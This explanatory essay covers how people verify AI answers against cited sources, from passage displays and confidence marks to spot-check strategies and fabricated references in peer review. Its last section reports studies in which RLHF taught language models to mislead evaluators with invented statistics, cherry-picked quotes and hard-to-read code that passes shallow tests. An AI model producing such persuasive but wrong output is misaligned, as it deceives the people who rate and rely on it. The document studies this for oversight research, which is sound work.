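Partial support is harder to notice because so much of the cited page matches the answer. One answer that Li and Aral collected said adults aged 19 to 26 should have a tetanus booster every ten years. The cited article did recommend boosters, but for a much wider age range. A reader who opened it would have found the right subject and vaccine, and might well have stopped checking. A 40-year-old who trusted the answer could have concluded that they didn't need a booster.

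In 7.0% of cases in the spring audit, none of the cited pages that Xu and colleagues could read made the claim. This was the most common failure, and it is one of the slowest to confirm because the reader has to go through every cited page. A cited page contradicted the claim in 2.7% of cases, and the cited pages disagreed with one another in 1.4%.

Someone who clicks a link, sees a suitable headline and returns to the answer has ruled out only the most obvious citation failures. They may also feel more certain than if they had never clicked. Showing the relevant passage beside the claim would save them from searching for it, but they would still have to notice any discrepancy, such as a wrong age range.

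## How to show people the evidence

The designers of an AI system decide how much of a source check to leave to the reader. They can provide a link and let the reader do everything else, or they can have a second AI system compare the claim with the source so that the reader only has to accept its verdict. Most designs fall in between. The more work the software takes over, the less of the source the reader sees, and the harder it is to notice when the software is wrong.

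| Display | Step it shortens | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the whole source | Finding the citation | Nothing, but the reader may never reach the passage |
| Link to the exact passage | Finding the passage | Evidence elsewhere in the source |
| Preview on hover | Opening the source and finding the passage | Errors in words that have no preview |
| Quoted passage beside the claim | The same, without any action by the reader | The context of the passage |
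| Claim-by-claim matching | Splitting up the answer and comparing it with the source | Mistakes in the matching |
| AI-written explanation | Comparing and deciding | Evidence against the AI's verdict |

### From a link to the exact passage

People who are given only a whole document mostly search it for keywords. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) asked eight people to judge AI answers about police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and company finances. When participants had no passage to start from, or an inadequate one, they typically tried about two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches. Journalists who work with the researchers have the same problem with more than 3,500 police cases, which run to 1.5 million pages. An engineer on that project built a keyword search that cut reviewing time to a seventh,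 but it flagged many irrelevant passages and missed many relevant ones.

A link can instead take the reader straight to the sentences behind a claim. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes one way to produce such links. The model first selects short passages from the source documents, then writes each sentence from them, and those passages become the citations. For answers to questions, this cut the cited text from about 2,150 tokens (words or parts of words) per sentence to 48. Annotators needed 35 seconds to check whether the citations supported an answer, compared with 59 seconds when the citations pointed to whole documents. For summaries of several documents, the time fell from 47 seconds to 22.

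The short citations fully supported 94.4% of the sentences in answers, compared with 87.6% for whole-document citations. In summaries they did worse, at 79.9% against 89.3%. But about 42% of the 109 sentences that annotators marked as unsupported had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the highlight or the one next to it. A reader who sees only the highlighted words may therefore reject a claim that the source supports. If the link opens the source at the highlight, the reader can check the neighbouring sentences with almost no extra effort.

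*PageGuide* (2026) tests a browser extension that locates the evidence for an AI answer on the web page itself. Participants correctly accepted 86% of right answers with the extension and 71% without it, and they detected 70% of wrong answers with it and 60% without it. They confirmed right answers faster, in 71 seconds instead of 82, but saved almost no time on wrong ones, probably because there is no supporting sentence to find, so readers don't know when to stop looking. The extension saved time only when the evidence was visual, such as a picture. With text, people took 70 seconds either way.

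Most systems attach a citation to a whole sentence, although a reader may doubt only one date or name in it. *LAQuer* (2025) describes a method that finds the source passage for just the phrase a reader selects. This makes the cited passages much shorter, but facts that the AI has reworded to make sense on their own are still hard to trace. The method also needs many extra model calls. It was evaluated with an automatic score and a small human analysis, which don't show whether readers would catch more errors.

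### Previews on hover

A preview lets the reader see the evidence without leaving the answer. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a system that does this for text based on data tables. The model writes the name of a table entry wherever a figure belongs, and ordinary software then fills in the value. When the reader points at a number in a basketball report, a box shows which entry in the match statistics it came from. The model chose the right entry more than 99% of the time. Software that searched the table for a matching value afterwards was right 35% to 46% of the time, because the same number can appear in several places.

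Torroba Hennigen and colleagues then gave 60 people four reports each, two with previews and two without. The researchers had planted an error in some reports by replacing one figure with another from the table that differed by no more than two. People were 20% faster with the previews, but no better at telling whether a report contained an error. The previews also don't cover the words around the numbers, so a report could call a heavy defeat narrow and still have every figure linked correctly.

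*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) found a much larger benefit. Its 20 participants, most of them from a patient and family advisory council, answered questions about medical notes with an AI summary alongside. In half of the tasks, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching words in the note. When the summary contained a real error by GPT-4, the highlights raised the share of questions answered correctly from 12.5% to 70% and cut the average time from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. Participants were about equally confident either way, so without the highlights they didn't realise how badly they were doing.

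The two results probably differ because the participants had different tasks. In the basketball study, people knew they were looking for an error and would have compared the numbers with the table anyway, so the previews only saved time. The people reading medical notes were trying to answer questions, and may not have doubted the summary until a highlight showed them a contradiction. They would also have found it hard to search the notes themselves. For example, one summary mentioned an abnormal heart sound, which the note recorded as "II/VI SEM at apex".

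A language model created the highlights, and specialists who reviewed 159 of them found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off and 12 wrong. A wrong highlight can make an invented claim look as if it has a source. Correcting everything in advance is expensive, because experts took 10 to 25 minutes to check a typical 150-word summary and its links, which comes to $10 to $25 at the $60 an hour the researchers paid.

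### Passages beside the claim

People are much more likely to look at evidence that is close to the claim. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI support, about two thirds of participants opened every evidence document, and almost all opened at least one for each claim. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to outside sources. The evidence in the 2026 study opened beside the claim instead of on another website, which probably made people more likely to open it. But the AI's explanations also referred to the evidence, and people who have agreed to check facts are likely to look at evidence anyway.

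The designer still needs a way to choose the passage. Asking the model which sentences it used isn't reliable. When Lin and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, now an old model, and then gave it only the sentences it had named, it reached the same answer just 74% of the time. Their own method, BLIP, removes sentences from the source without changing the model's answer, and stops when removing any other sentence would change it. The resulting passages averaged between 3% and 12% of the source text across five sets of documents, and finding a passage usually cost slightly more than answering the question.

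The eight participants rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages from a standard search. They said BLIP's passages had the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the others. These results are encouraging, but they reflect the opinions of a very small group and don't measure how many wrong answers the participants caught. The maze experiments showed that people can value an explanation even when it doesn't clearly reduce their errors.

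### Matching claim by claim

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) also automates much of the comparison. It splits an AI answer and the research papers behind it into individual claims, then matches the two lists. The reader can see which of the answer's claims match claims in the papers and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out. Ordinary citations can't show these omissions because the answer contains no text to attach a link to.

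Twenty-six NASA researchers used PaperTrail to revise a 300-word AI draft about Mars missions. They revised another draft with a simpler display, in which clicking on a sentence showed the exact source text. Afterwards, their average trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler display. But they changed the drafts by about the same amount. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the revised drafts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler display.

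Lack of time probably explains part of this, since a display that makes people more sceptical is of little use if they can't act on their doubts. Participants had about 20 minutes for each draft. PaperTrail had ready answers to a set of suggested questions, but it took around 90 seconds to answer a new one, so four new questions would have taken about six minutes. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure, and one reported relying on the AI more because of it. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, and one complained that it was too cluttered for a small laptop.

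The amount of editing is also a crude measure of checking. Someone who checks a draft carefully and finds nothing wrong will leave it alone, and someone who corrects one important number will barely change the score. PaperTrail didn't lead to more rewriting in the experiment, but that result can't show whether the final drafts contained fewer errors.

The matching can be wrong too. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the claim-extraction step on two collections of scientific text. It found 62% of the listed claims in one and 88% in the other, though these figures may be too low because the lists were imperfect. If the software misses a claim in a paper, an answer that repeats the claim correctly may look unsupported.

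### Full article, passages or AI explanation

Irons and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared three ways of showing people evidence. They gave each of 162 people 15 AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article. A second group could see only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third could see only a language model's explanation.

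| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Detection rate (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Seconds per error caught (derived) | 207 | 136 | 209 |

Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, and the differences could be due to chance. The AI explanation cut the time almost in half, but similar accuracy doesn't show that it was the best choice, because most of the answers were right and people could score well by accepting nearly everything.

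The detection rate can be calculated from accuracy and acceptance. Suppose a group judges 100 answers, 30 of which are wrong, and detects a share d of the wrong ones. Its correct judgments are the right answers it accepts plus the wrong answers it rejects. Its acceptances are the right answers it accepts plus the wrong answers it accepts. Subtracting acceptances from correct judgments leaves

30d − 30(1 − d) = 60d − 30

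For the AI explanation, the difference is 80.8 − 86.5 = −5.7, so d is about 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.74 for the full article and 0.81 for the passages. These values are approximate because the share of wrong answers was 30% only on average.

Irons and colleagues' chart and tests for the wrong answers fit this pattern. People given AI explanations did significantly worse than people given the passages (by 1.78 standard deviations) or the full article (by 1.18). The difference between 74% and 81% is much smaller and may be due to chance.

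The time spent per error caught is the time per judgment divided by the number of errors caught per judgment. For the AI explanation, this is 25.4 / (0.3 × 0.405), or about 209 seconds. The AI explanation is the fastest display, but it saves no time per error caught compared with the full article, because people make each judgment in about half the time and catch only about half as many errors. Showing passages instead of the full article reduces the time per error caught by about a third.

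The recorded times cover only correct judgments, so the true figures may differ. If mistaken judgments took twice as long, the passages would still be the most efficient, at about 159 seconds per error caught, compared with 237 for the full article and 249 for the explanation. The full article would also be less efficient if people needed it for only one claim, since participants in the experiment could use what they had read for all five answers about it.

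People shown only the passages rejected more right answers than people shown the full article. If the three paragraphs didn't contain the evidence, participants couldn't look further, and some apparently decided that the answer was wrong. Whether this matters depends on how much it costs to reject a right claim. At the rates in the table, the analyst in the earlier example, whose AI system gets 5% of claims wrong, would gain about 25 cents more per claim from checking with passages than from checking with the full article. But if rejecting a right claim cost more than about $3.90, the extra rejections would outweigh that gain. Showing the passages first and keeping the full article one click away might avoid the problem, though Irons and colleagues didn't test that combination.

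The full article was most useful for complicated answers. For short facts, such as where a study took place, accuracy was about the same with all three displays. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal or the main finding, people given the full article did better than those given the AI explanation. They also scored higher than those given passages, but that difference could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

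The experiment was a harsh test of AI explanations. Participants expected a different AI to check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had instructed that AI to justify the answer. When the answer was wrong, it sometimes explained the error anyway, but otherwise it argued that the answer was right. The model was also small and far less capable than the best ones available now. A stronger model with neutral instructions would probably endorse fewer errors, and readers who followed it would detect more. But their detection rate would then depend mainly on the second AI, and their own judgment would add little.

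People can't easily tell when an explanation is misleading them. Those who read explanations rated their trust in the AI that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article and 4.3 for people with passages. The explanation readers missed about 60% of the errors, yet they were as confident in their judgments as everyone else.

An explanation doesn't have to recommend a decision. Irons and colleagues suggest having the AI make the case both for and against an answer. In other research, this has reduced overreliance but not eliminated it. Breaking the explanation into steps may also help. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people identified the exact wrong step in an AI's reasoning 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% of the time with plain text. But checking reasoning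 is a different task from checking a source, because every step can follow logically from the one before even if the first one misquotes the source.

### What a selected passage leaves out

An accurate quotation can still mislead, because the reader doesn't know what the software left out, which is often context. One passage that BLIP selected from a police report named an officer under the heading "Use of force details" but left it unclear whether he had used force himself. The Oscars finishing time from a page about the previous year's ceremony would still look convincing in a short quotation.

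A passage can also lead to the right answer without being evidence for it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about when a scientific paper was published. The software may select an entry from the paper's reference list that contains the same year but describes a different paper. The model gives the same answer from this entry as from the full text, so the passage passes BLIP's test. Only a careful reader will notice that the entry doesn't support the answer.

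Short passages are especially poor evidence for claims about a whole document. For example, BLIP could offer the single number 3 as evidence that the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, because the average of 3 alone is also 3. Similarly, a passage that mentions an officer once is enough to produce the answer that a report mentions the officer at most three times, but it can't rule out a fourth mention elsewhere. To check such claims, the reader needs to see every relevant entry.

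BLIP's approach is most dangerous when the model has overlooked something, because BLIP keeps only enough text to produce the model's answer. Suppose a company report gives revenue of $5 million on page 3 and corrects it to $4 million in a note on page 40. A model that misses the note answers $5 million. Deleting the note doesn't change that answer, so BLIP deletes it and shows the reader only page 3, which appears to confirm the answer.

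Search by similarity can cause the same problem. Irons and colleagues used the AI's answer as part of the search for relevant paragraphs, so the three paragraphs shown were those most similar to the answer. A paragraph that contradicted the answer in different words could rank too low to appear.

Designers can reduce these risks by showing the passage in its place in the document, with its heading and date, and by searching separately for evidence against the claim. They can also show more than one passage, though in Lin and colleagues' tests, finding up to five passages instead of one raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original answer. Software should confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the source. For totals, comparisons and claims that something never happened, designers should direct the reader to the full document. A participant in the PaperTrail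 study asked for more help finding the original context, saying that AI errors often come from "stripping context".

### Testing a display with planted errors

People can like a display, trust it and feel confident using it while missing most errors, so the only safe way to judge a display is to count the errors people catch with it. The experiments above suggest the following procedure.

1. Collect real answers from the system and have someone who knows the subject check them against the full sources. Keep the right ones, along with any real errors that turn up.
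2. Make a wrong version of each right claim. Irons and colleagues asked a model for plausible but incorrect answers, then edited them to match the right ones in format and level of detail. The best planted errors resemble the system's real mistakes, such as a wrong year, a missing condition or a correlation presented as a cause.
3. Run the display again on each wrong version. A passage that the software chose for the right claim may expose the error too easily, because in normal use the software would be looking for passages that match the wrong claim.
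4. Assign people to displays at random, and let one group work with the full source. Each person should see some claims in the right version and others in the wrong version, but never both versions of the same claim.
5. Let people accept a claim, reject it or leave it undecided, and ask those who reject it to point to the error. Otherwise, someone who rejects claims at random will seem to be detecting errors.
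6. Record the time for every judgment, including mistaken ones, and whether the person looked at the evidence.
7. Calculate the detection rate, the underreliance rate and the time per error caught. Do this separately for simple facts and for claims that draw on several parts of the source.

The test needs enough planted errors to detect a difference between the displays. If 40 people use each display and each person sees five errors, people have 200 chances to catch an error with each display. If they catch around 75% of errors, a difference of less than about nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. The real margin is wider because the same person's judgments tend to be similar. A test of this size can distinguish a detection rate of 81% from one of 40%, but not from one of 74%.

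A display that does well in the test may still fail in everyday use because people don't look at it. Irons and colleagues excluded most responses from participants who hadn't opened the evidence, so their detection rates describe people who did look. Suppose that people at work open the passages for 26% of claims, as participants did with sources in the Theta experiment, and detect 81% of the errors in those claims. If they catch no errors in the other claims, they detect only about 21% overall. A passage that is always visible would have a higher detection rate, 30%, even if people read it for 60% of claims and caught just half of the errors in those.

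People are also likely to be more alert in a test where 30% of the claims are wrong than at work, where errors may be rare. But a realistic share of errors makes the test much longer. If 3% of claims are wrong, a person has to judge about 167 claims to see five errors, which takes an hour and a half at 33 seconds each. A team can instead plant a few errors in its normal work over several months. It should tell staff about this without saying where the errors are, and keep a list so it can remove them all before the work goes out.

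## Which claims to check when time is short

Suppose an AI system has written a report with 40 claims. Checking every source would take about two hours, but the person who has to approve the report has half an hour. They could pick claims at random, start with those where a minute of checking avoids the most loss, or check those the system marks as uncertain.

### Picking claims at random

Random sampling requires no guess about where the errors are. Suppose k of the N claims are wrong and the checker picks n claims. The first pick misses the wrong claims with probability (N − k)/N, the second with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these gives the chance of missing all of them, so the chance of reaching at least one is

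1 − (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

If 4 of 40 claims are wrong and a reader checks 5 at random, the chance that all 5 are correct is 36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36, or about 0.57. The chance that the 5 include at least one wrong claim is therefore about 43%.

| Wrong claims in 40 | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% | 50% |
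| 2 | 24% | 44% | 76% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | 69% | 92% | over 99% |

These figures hold only if the checker recognises every wrong claim. If the checker recognises only four in five, the chance of catching at least one of the 4 wrong claims falls from 43% to 35% with 5 checks, and from 70% to 60% with 10.

Ten random checks catch one of the four wrong claims on average, leaving three in the report. Random sampling is more useful for deciding whether a report is good enough to use than for correcting it, but a small sample can still mislead. Five checks would miss all four wrong claims 57% of the time.

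The main strength of random spot checks is that they can catch errors where the checker wouldn't expect them. For the same reason, they can discourage careless work.

### Ranking by loss avoided per minute

Under the earlier rule, a check avoids an average loss of q × s × L, where q is the chance of an error, s is the chance that the check reveals it, and L is the loss from accepting it. To choose among many claims, the checker can divide this loss by the minutes each check takes and start with the claim that has the highest result. In this invented example, s is 80% for every check and about 4 of the 40 claims are wrong.

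| Type of claim | Number | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Minutes per check | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures behind the main recommendation | 4 | 10% | $500 | 5 | $8.00 |
| Research findings | 10 | 20% | $100 | 5 | $3.20 |
| Names and dates | 20 | 5% | $20 | 1 | $0.80 |
| Background | 6 | 10% | $10 | 5 | $0.16 |

In half an hour, a checker who follows the ranking can check the four figures and two of the findings, which avoids an average loss of $192. Someone who picks claims at random would check about ten and avoid $85. Someone who starts with the quickest checks would check all the names and dates plus two findings, but avoid only $48.

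Counting the errors caught reverses the order. Doing the quickest checks first catches 1.12 errors on average, picking claims at random catches 0.8, and following the ranking catches 0.64. A manager who rewards people for the number of errors they find would therefore encourage them to check names and dates.

The estimates can be rough. A checker who thought an error in the key figures would cost $250 instead of $500 would still check those figures first. Misjudging where the errors are is more serious. Suppose the checker shortlists ten claims and has time to check five. If the shortlist contains 3 of the 4 wrong claims, the chance of checking at least one of them is 92%, about twice the chance with random sampling. If it contains none, the chance is zero, and the checker may take the clean result as a sign that the claims are right.

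A checker can guard against this by using one of the five checks on a random claim from outside the shortlist. This lowers the chance of reaching an error from 92% to 84% if the shortlist is good, and raises it from zero to 13% if the shortlist is bad. A 13% chance is little protection for a single report, but over ten reports with bad shortlists, the random checks have a 76% chance of reaching at least one wrong claim, which would show that the shortlists are missing errors.

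### Following the system's confidence marks

Some AI systems can display a confidence mark, which is a label, number or colour that shows the system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. People could use these marks to check the least confident claims first, but this order would ignore the loss from an error and the time a check takes, because a mark estimates only q. The marks can also change whether people check at all.

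In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or search the web before they decided. One group saw no uncertainty marks. The others saw a bar for the uncertainty of the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or the answer with its uncertain words shaded red.

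People who saw a score for each step checked less than people who saw no marks. They clicked links for 32% of the answers rather than 56%, and searched the web for 25% rather than 34%. Shading individual words had no clear effect on checking, but it raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The rise was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. None of the marks made people more accurate, and all four groups answered between 62% and 66% of the questions correctly.

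Some of the lost checks may have been unnecessary. The group with step scores searched about half as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong, so the scores may have helped people decide when to search. The three kinds of mark also differed in design and in how the researchers calculated them, so the level of detail may not have caused the different results.

Shaded words are a particularly poor guide to what needs checking, because the shading was based on the probability the model gave each word as it wrote. A word may have a low probability because several others would do just as well, and a common misconception may be made up entirely of high-probability words.

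A much larger experiment suggests that people believe signs of confidence whether or not those signs are reliable. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a medicine. Most of the screenshots included a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On average, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the sign showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. In the same analysis, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the sign affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

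The researchers also compared designs, including labels, percentages and source icons. The differences were small and disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Because participants saw only a screenshot, the experiment can't show whether the marks would have changed how often they checked. But in interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some would use a confidence mark to decide how much research to do themselves. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

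Confidence estimates are more useful when software turns them into a short list of things to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to review two long AI answers before passing them to a teammate, with exactly five checks for each. For one answer, every sentence was labeled as having low, medium or high support. For the other, participants used U-Lens, which picks out specific doubtful details, ranks them and explains what might be wrong with each.

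| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Judgments that were correct | 62.5% | 72.5% |

There is good evidence that U-Lens helped people choose what to check, but not that it helped them reach the right verdict, because the difference in correct judgments could be due to chance. Both displays used the same statistical model to estimate how well a statement was supported, so U-Lens's advantage probably came mostly from the ranking and the explanations. The researchers trained that model on 7,059 pieces of AI text that another AI system had checked against the web, which made its estimates better grounded than a chatbot's opinion of its own answer.

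With a more accurate AI system, people using U-Lens would waste a larger share of their checks on correct claims. The answers in the study came from a small model, and the researchers left out any that were nearly free of errors. Suppose a list includes 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. If 30% of all claims are wrong, 77% of the claims on the list are wrong. If only 2% of all claims are wrong, that share falls to 14%.

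Participants also noticed that a shortlist of claims to check can leave errors elsewhere unchecked. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems in the unmarked text.

### Reference checking in peer review

Peer reviewers regularly have to choose which claims to check, because a paper may cite a hundred others. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers in computing and surveyed 203 for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*. The most common obstacles to checking whether a source supports a claim were lack of time (88%) and difficulty finding the exact statement (63%). Unfamiliarity with the field (43%) and restricted access to the cited paper (40%) were also common.

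Reviewers mostly rank citations by importance. They are most thorough with citations for a paper's methods and for the earlier results it compares itself with, and they give background citations much less attention. One interviewee said that perhaps three to five of a hundred cited papers were truly important. Ranking by importance is a sensible way to estimate how much an error would matter, but it doesn't account for how likely an error is.

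Invented references often appear in places reviewers skip. Stringhini and Blackburn screened submissions to two conferences whose paper selection they ran. In *Is This the Real Life?*, they report repeatedly finding paragraphs in which every reference was invented. These paragraphs were in "Related Work" sections, which summarise earlier research and where most reviewers wouldn't look. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, surveyed researchers and found that 23 of 30 reviewers didn't check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a reference was fake.

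Adding reviewers helps less when they all check the same references. Suppose a paper has 52 references, two of them invented. A reviewer who looks up five at random has an 18% chance of finding at least one of the fakes. Four reviewers who do this independently have a 56% chance. But if all four look up the same five important references, they do no better than one reviewer, and they miss both fakes if those are in the background section.

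Many invented references get through peer review. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 of them in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, estimate that roughly one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two that year. Xu, Qiu and colleagues found at least one untraceable reference in only 1.61% of the 2025 papers at eight AI and security venues. Their figure is lower partly because they compared only titles, while Russinovich and colleagues also counted real titles with substantially wrong author lists.

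Some untraceable references don't come from AI. The rate at those eight venues already averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024, a period that began before ChatGPT, and researchers have long copied faulty references from one another. But the recent rise is steep. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited four large collections of papers and conservatively estimated that the collections gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

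Software can check for these much faster than people can. Stringhini and Blackburn's program looked up 9,777 references from 187 papers in 22 minutes. Looking them up by hand would take 326 hours at two minutes each. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of their program at about 4 cents a paper.

People still have to sort out the false alarms. In a test on 50 papers known to contain invented references, Stringhini and Blackburn's program flagged 172 of 2,649 references. The two researchers checked these in minutes and confirmed 107 as invented. About half of the 65 false alarms arose because the program misread the paper's text. A more thorough review takes far longer. Xu, Qiu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to examine 2,530 flagged references, of which 739 were untraceable.

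A false alarm can do serious harm if a conference rejects the paper because of it. ICLR (2026), another AI conference, therefore had at least three people review each flagged paper. Some false alarms there arose because authors had translated a foreign title into English. The chairs of ACL, a conference on language technology, also had experts confirm what their software flagged. They found non-existent references in more than 100 papers they had already accepted for 2026.

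Reviewers seem willing to divide the work in this way. In the *GhostCite* survey, 70% of respondents strongly supported automatic reference checks when authors submit a paper. The reviewers in Fang and colleagues' survey would give AI more freedom with background citations than with those about methods, theory or criticism of other work. When asked which tools they would like, 72 of the 203 mentioned help finding the supporting passage, and only 15 mentioned a check that the source exists.

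### An order of work and a stopping rule

Someone with a 40-claim report and half an hour could proceed as follows.

1. Run software on every citation to test whether the source exists and whether any quotation appears in it word for word. Look up whatever it flags.
2. Delete claims that the report doesn't need.
3. For each remaining claim, estimate the loss from an error, the chance of one and the minutes a check would take. Raise the chance if the system has made similar mistakes before or marks the claim as uncertain. Don't lower it because the system is confident.
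4. Rank the claims by loss avoided per minute, and reserve about one check in five for random picks from the lower half of the list.
5. Work down the list. If a source turns out to be much longer than expected, revise the estimate and move the claim down.
6. After finding an error, move up other claims that rest on the same source or come from the same paragraph, since errors often occur together.

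The checker should stop when checking the next claim on the list would prevent less loss per minute than a minute of their time is worth. In the example above, where a minute is worth 50 cents, the checker should check everything except the six background claims, which would take an hour and a half. If the half hour runs out first, the checker should ask for more time, remove the riskiest unchecked claims or tell readers which claims nobody has checked.

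This rule doesn't apply to the random picks, because they test the ranking itself. One or two picks per report are too few to judge the ranking, so the checker should keep a running count across reports. If one in ten low-ranked claims is wrong, five picks will include two or more errors about 8% of the time. If three in ten are wrong, that rises to 47%. Two errors in the first five picks are therefore a good reason to distrust the ranking and check the next report in full. It takes 29 correct picks in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten low-ranked claims are wrong.

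## Training models with raters who cannot read the whole source

A rater who skips a source can do more damage than a peer reviewer who lets one bad paper through by skipping a reference. Developers use the rater's judgments to train or evaluate a model, so a mistake can affect every answer the model writes afterwards.

### How a rating becomes a training signal

In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, because paying people to rate every answer the chatbot writes during training would cost too much. Finally, they train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Sometimes they also have the chatbot write several answers and keep only the highest-scoring one.

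The reward model can learn only what the ratings contain. If raters don't open the source, they can't tell a supported claim from an equally convincing unsupported one, so training doesn't favor the supported one. Unsupported claims may even get higher ratings, because they can leave out the source's qualifications and exceptions.

Suppose a chatbot can report a finding as cautiously as the source does or more strongly than the source supports. Suppose also that raters who open the source always choose the cautious version, while those who don't choose the stronger one 70% of the time. If raters open the source in 26% of comparisons, as participants did in the Theta experiment, the stronger version wins 0.74 × 0.70, or about 52%, of comparisons. Training pushes the chatbot towards whichever version scores higher, so even this narrow majority may lead it to overstate most findings. The cautious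 version would win most comparisons only if raters opened the source in more than about 29% of them.

### Ratings that made errors harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect. It used two small models, now long out of date. One answered questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

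People then judged the models' work from before and after RLHF. For the reading questions, 35 freelancers had the passage and three minutes per answer, though reading the whole passage would have taken about 15 minutes. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the code and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, ratings from a similar task | Reading, general chatbot ratings | Programs |
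|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that people approved | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Overreliance rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. After training on ratings from a similar task, the model argued so persuasively that people judged its answers less accurately than random guessing would have.

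The time limits applied only to the people who tested the models, not to those whose ratings trained them. The ratings from a similar task came from judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), who could take as long as they liked but weren't allowed to read the story. The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where anonymous visitors compare two models' answers, often within a minute or so. For the programs, Wen and colleagues simulated a rater by running the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. The experiment therefore can't show how a rater's time limit affects training, but it is good evidence that training on shallow checks makes a model's errors harder for other people to catch.

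Two further results support this. People worked about as hard on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the extra errors. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes, and on programs they spent slightly longer than before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead of seeming correct, accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

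After RLHF, the reading model gave arguments for wrong answers more consistently, using more convincing invented evidence or real fragments picked from the passage. Its answer to a question about open-access journals included made-up economic statistics, which the judge cited as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people relied on the few tests they wrote themselves. One such program passed all of its judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program it wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3%, but was laid out clearly enough for people to find the mistake.

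Developers who spot-check a few answers to see whether training has worked may be misled in the same way. They need to check more thoroughly than the raters did, preferably with the help of people who have read the source.

### Giving the rater a quotation

One remedy is to show raters the evidence, much as a passage display does for ordinary readers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, open pages and save extracts. After saving at least one extract, the model wrote an answer citing what it had saved.

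Raters compared two answers at a time, using the extracts to judge whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable source. They didn't have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. Even so, each comparison took about ten minutes, so the roughly 21,500 that the team collected took about 3,600 hours. Two raters agreed on the better answer 73% of the time.

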